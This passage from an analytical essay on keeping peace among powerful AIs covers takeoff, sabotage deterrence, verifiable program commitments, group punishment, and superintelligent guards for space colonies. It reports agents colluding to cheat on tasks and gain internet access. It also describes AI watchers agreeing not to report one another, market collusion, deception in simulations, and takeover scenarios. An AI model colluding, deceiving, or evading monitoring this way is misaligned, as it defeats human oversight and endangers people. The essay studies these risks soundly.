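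| Hanson and Assadi | Many AIs of differing ability join the human economy gradually | Nothing beyond respect for the law | They need a common system of property and cannot easily agree to leave humans out |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One AI may take over, or several may share power | Almost nothing | They can trust one another without including humans |

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to something far stronger, happens so fast that one AI surpasses everyone else. That AI would have no reason to fear or reassure anyone. Much therefore depends on whether AI systems can speed up their own improvement without limit. Economists measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

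Assadi thought there was about an even chance that r had been above 1 in recent years, though he called the estimates extremely noisy. He expected r to be lower when AIs had to improve themselves with a fixed stock of chips and no new data from outside. In an essay last edited in January 2026, he put the chance of a runaway software explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. Anyone who thinks an explosion is much more likely has less reason to rely on property rights. A slow takeoff would still be dangerous, because power can concentrate gradually, as it did among Iceland's chieftains.

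Assadi finds Tasmania the hardest case to answer. British colonists seized the whole island in the 19th century and sent the surviving Tasmanians to a settlement where most of them died. He concludes that humans would be in the most danger if a separate and much stronger society of AIs appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI grew up inside human organisations.

If a single AI comes to dominate, precedent cannot protect anyone, and people have to hope that it values them for their own sake or that their taxes are worth more to it than their land. If several AIs remain, people still have some influence over whom the law protects, because for now they write the laws. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends giving humans and AIs the same laws and encouraging a wide range of AIs and human-machine combinations, so that there is no obvious line between those the law protects and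 those it doesn't.

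## Keeping the peace among AI agents of similar strength

If several AIs remain and no human can punish any of them, they will be like Hobbes's kings. They could deter one another, make promises that the others can check, jointly punish whoever breaks a rule, or accept a guard stronger than any of them. An arrangement that keeps the peace among AIs may not protect the people living beside them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

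The best-known proposal for deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), concerns the states that build AI rather than the AIs themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence undisturbed, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one.

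Saboteurs could begin by spying and then quietly corrupt the AI's training. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this order of escalation clear to one another in advance, to build large data centres far from cities, and not to harden them against attack.

The threat works if it makes the project a bad investment. Suppose a project costs 20 and would be worth 100 to the state that completed it. If rivals have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, the state's expected return is 10 − 20 = −10, so it does not start. If they have a 50 per cent chance, the expected return is 50 − 20 = 30, so it goes ahead.

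In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project, because developers watch training closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If sabotage only cut the value of success from 100 to 80, the state in the example could still expect 60.

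Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, add that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. The objection is also weaker early in a project, because a state that stops then keeps the money it has not yet spent.

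It is harder to know when to act. For Hendrycks and colleagues, one warning sign would be thousands of AIs designing their successors without human help. Abecassis thinks this sign may come too late, since the work could move faster than rivals could detect it and respond. States could threaten sabotage to force inspections, but he points out that they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Jason Ross Arnold also argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

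Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years to respond, and that threats can work without an exact trigger. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would lead it to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But an AI improving its successor inside a data centre is less obvious than a blackout.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), compare the proposal unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, in which a victim can reliably retaliate and usually knows who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage does not depend on retaliation, because a state would strike before its rival finished. This answers the objection but removes much of what makes nuclear deterrence stable. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*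 (2025), a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1−π)D) / π

Here I is the resources used in attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 102. If π is one tenth, the prize must be worth more than 910. The winner of a race to superintelligence faces no retaliation, because the loser can no longer hurt it. A state that is falling behind therefore has reason to attack early, as some German generals wanted to do in 1914.

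Better computer security could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

AIs of similar strength could use the same kind of threat against one another's chips and power plants, but the threat would be credible only while they remained similar. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), one country's economy grows by 150 per cent a year and another's by 100 per cent, so after ten years the first is about nine times larger. If m is 2, the first country would then win a war between them 99 per cent of the time. A balance can fail this way without anyone attacking. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking unowned resources in the solar system, which might increase its energy supply a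 billionfold.

Humans benefit from sabotage as long as they decide when to use it. If AIs decide instead, each will protect what it values. Two AIs that deter each other could still divide up the property of people who don't deter either of them.

### Promises that others can check

Software agents might be able to avoid both of Fearon's main causes of war, private information and the commitment problem, because one agent could let another read its program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how this could bring peace even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. If both submit a program that keeps the peace with an identical program and attacks any other, each gets 3 under the furniture payoffs. A player who submitted a different program would be attacked and get at most 1.

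Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would stop cooperating if their texts differed by a single comma. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues therefore designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them, even if its text is different.

Such promises would have prevented the war between A, who was declining, and B, who was growing stronger. If B could change its own program so that it would never demand more than half the territory, and A could check the change, neither would gain by fighting now.

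Private information is harder to deal with, because an agent cannot safely show a rival every secret. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that examine a site and report only whether it complies with an agreement. In principle, an inspector could also examine two armies and report only a division of the disputed territory that both sides should prefer to war. If two agents want something that cannot be divided, they could draw lots and bind themselves to accept the result.

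The two agents could build a third agent to enforce their deal and give it their weapons, instead of trusting each other's programs. Each would need to understand only the new agent, which they could make much simpler than themselves. They could hand over the weapons a little at a time, so that neither gained much by cheating. If each starts with 100 units of arms and gives up one per step, then after 34 steps the enforcer has 68 units and is stronger than either agent, which has 66. After 51 steps, the enforcer is stronger than both together, and they can no longer remove it if they made a mistake.

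Mistakes are likely because the programs in these models are short and clear, while present AI systems consist of huge numbers of learned values, and reading those values does not reliably show what a system will do. An agent could also show one program and run another. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes secure hardware that certifies which program an agent is running, and deposits that the agent loses if it breaks a contract. Ruan's foundation issues its own digital token, so it has an interest in the scheme. The hardware could not show that a certified program was safe, and an agent strong enough to seize the hardware might not fear losing a deposit.

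Unequal skill at inspecting programs can prevent a deal even when both sides are honest. Suppose an agreement is worth 6 to each agent if both keep it and 0 to an agent whose partner betrays it, while staying armed is worth 4. An agent should sign only if it thinks the risk of betrayal is below one third. If it initially sees an even chance that its partner's program contains a hidden instruction to betray it, whether it signs depends on how well it can inspect the program.

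| Share of hidden instructions the inspector finds | Risk left after finding nothing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Refuse |
| 20% | 44% | Refuse |
| 60% | 29% | Sign |
| 90% | 9% | Sign |

Both sides must sign a deal, so the side less skilled at inspection decides whether there is one. Among superintelligences, humans would be the least skilled inspectors, and they also cannot open their own minds to inspection. They might have to rely on AIs to inspect for them, or be left out.

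People can still make agreements that can be checked while AIs are weaker. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and inspect the data centres that used them. The project estimates that a country which hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so imperfect inspection would still leave enough time to respond. A threat to destroy the other side's chips also backs the agreement.

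In the scenario, AIs from different companies and countries would also watch one another and report anything suspicious to people. If AIs had better ways to make binding deals, this safeguard could weaken, since the watchers could agree not to report one another. In an essay, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe groups of AI agents that chose leaders in the summer of 2026 and worked together to cheat on tasks and gain internet access.

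### Punishment by the group

A larger number of agents could keep order by acting together against any that broke the rules. Suppose ten agents are equally strong and m is 2. If nine of them fight the tenth, they win 99 per cent of the time. If they wait until it has conquered one of them and taken its resources, the remaining eight face an opponent twice as strong as each of them and win 94 per cent of the time. If they wait until it has conquered four, they win only half the time. They therefore need a common standard for when to act, as the customers in Hadfield and Weingast's model did. Each must also join the fight instead of leaving it to the others.

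Researchers have looked for this behaviour with a public goods game, which economists first used with people. Suppose four players each have 20 tokens and can put any number into a shared pot, and every token in the pot pays each player 0.4 tokens. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 32. If one puts in nothing and the other three put in everything, the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24. In a second stage, players can pay one token to take three from someone else. If each contributor spends two tokens on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 18 and ends up with 26, less than the 32 it would have got by contributing. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2000 that contributions fell over time when people could not punish and rose when they could.

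AI agents do not always cooperate, even when they can join a group that punishes free riders, who keep their own tokens while benefiting from what others contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose in every round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 to reward or punish each other, and each token used this way either gave another member one token or took away three. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, tended to become free riders, while some models without this step cooperated well. A more capable agent may be better at noticing that it can gain by free riding.

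In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four AI agents played ten rounds, and the chance to punish did not increase cooperation with any size of model tested. For sanctions to work, agents that contribute more should be punished less, but these agents punished higher contributors more. The slope relating punishment to contribution, which should have been negative, was 0.62 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the learned values that determine its behaviour), 0.54 for one with 7 billion and 0.41 for one with 14 billion. Human free riders sometimes punish cooperators in revenge for being punished, but revenge cannot explain the pattern where it was strongest, because there it appeared in the first round. The agents seemed to target whoever stood out by contributing most.

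These models are far smaller than the best current ones, and the slope fell as model size increased, so the result is weak evidence about how powerful agents would behave. But it shows that giving agents the means to punish is not enough to create order.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, think that no real society of AI agents exists yet. In their view, one would need large numbers of agents that pursue separate goals, make their own decisions and live under shared rules. One simulation had 10,000 agents, but gave them cooperative goals. Another experiment found that agents could settle on shared conventions without central direction, though only two conventions were competing. This result is encouraging for collective punishment, which needs a shared standard. But Lee and colleagues also review market experiments in which agents colluded and divided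 up customers without being told to. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive during crises and gained wealth 234 per cent faster than honest ones.

Collective punishment among AI agents would protect humans only if the agents' common standard covered them. Sellers who agree to keep prices high also share a standard, and it harms their customers.

### A guard on every probe

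The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. War within its territory would end because nobody could challenge it. But a bad singleton would have no outside rivals, which have defeated many bad governments in the past.

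A singleton would normally enforce its rules by finding and punishing offenders, which becomes impractical across interstellar distances. Suppose a colony in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, seizes a neighbour's stars. The news would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth's galaxy, and a fleet would take at least as long to reach the colony. An aggressor that valued each year 0.0001 per cent less than the one before would give a penalty five million years away less than 1 per cent of its full weight. To deter it, the penalty would have to be about 150 times as large as the gain.

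*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal from the research group Forethought, adds that those in nearby galaxies would rather strengthen their own defences than put resources into such an expedition. Contracts have a similar problem, because one side could cheat for millions of years before the other found out. A footnote cites an estimate that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months.

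Distance weakens attackers as well, so each star might be able to defend itself. Forethought argues that this would not be enough, for three reasons. First, colonies might waste enormous resources racing to claim new stars. Second, one colony might be able to destroy everyone else, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at the speed of light. The researcher Damon Binder puts the chance that anyone could ever do this deliberately at about 25 per cent. Third, a cruel colony could create vast suffering behind defences that nobody could break. Avi Parrack also concluded, in an online comment, that strong defences alone would not prevent catastrophe. If a million billion star systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong in one of these ways, about a million of them would go wrong.

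Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard, which it calls a nightwatchman after Nozick's minimal state. The guard would always be strong enough to defeat anyone in the colony. It would watch heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligences, stop the few acts banned in every colony, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It could also enforce contracts between distant colonies if both sides asked, and might collect taxes for public goods. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. The guard would have to be aboard the first probe able to win a race for the stars, because one sent later might never catch up.

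Forethought also raises objections to its own plan. The first is that the rules could last almost forever. They would block moral progress if they were too broad or too hard to change, but someone would find a way around them if they were too narrow or too easy to change.

Another danger is that identical guards could all fail because of the same flaw. Using different designs makes it less likely that all the guards fail together, but more likely that some do. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all lose their protection. If they use 100 independent designs, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is flawed, though probably in only a few colonies. Variety is safer if a failure harms only the colony where it occurs, but much more dangerous if a single rogue colony could destroy everyone.

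The guard would also need to watch a lot, perhaps every large factory. Forethought says it would not trust any present government with such power. It suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the universe has expanded so much that galaxies can no longer affect one another, although this would leave nobody to prevent cruelty within each galaxy.

The space-governance supplement to *AI 2040* briefly raises the idea of sending a guard with each probe to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. It goes further than Forethought in suggesting who should own those resources. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026), people would receive claims on space resources that they could sell, perhaps with a tenth released immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. The essay objects that poorer people would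 sell their claims and be left permanently behind, as many Russians were after selling shares in state companies cheaply in the 1990s, and it would ban such sales. A guard would make this dispute more serious, because it would spend millions of years enforcing whatever distribution it was given.

The scenario also bans slavery and torture. In the online discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, critics note that even according to the scenario's supplement, defining these crimes precisely may require a superintelligence. People could write the rules to protect humans, but they would still depend on the guard to interpret those rules correctly.

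### Choosing between a balance and a guard

A balance among AIs can fail in any year, while a guard may be flawed from the start. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the balance has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and that the guard has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed but otherwise works for ever. The balance is safer for the first 22 years, but the chance that it collapses within a century is 63 per cent. Even a small yearly risk eventually adds up to more than almost any fixed one.

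If a balance breaks down, some of the parties may survive and build another, but nobody can remove a flawed guard that is stronger than everyone else. People therefore have to find the flaw before they give the guard power. This is a reason to keep a balance for a while, even a dangerous one, and use the time to test possible guards. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff they describe as temporary. *AI 2040* gives AIs a veto over nuclear launches only after years of joint inspection, and Forethought would delay sending out probes until people had thought carefully about the rules.

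Testing has to show that the guard will stop what it should and do nothing more. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guard won't go further. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for a system more capable than the people inspecting it.
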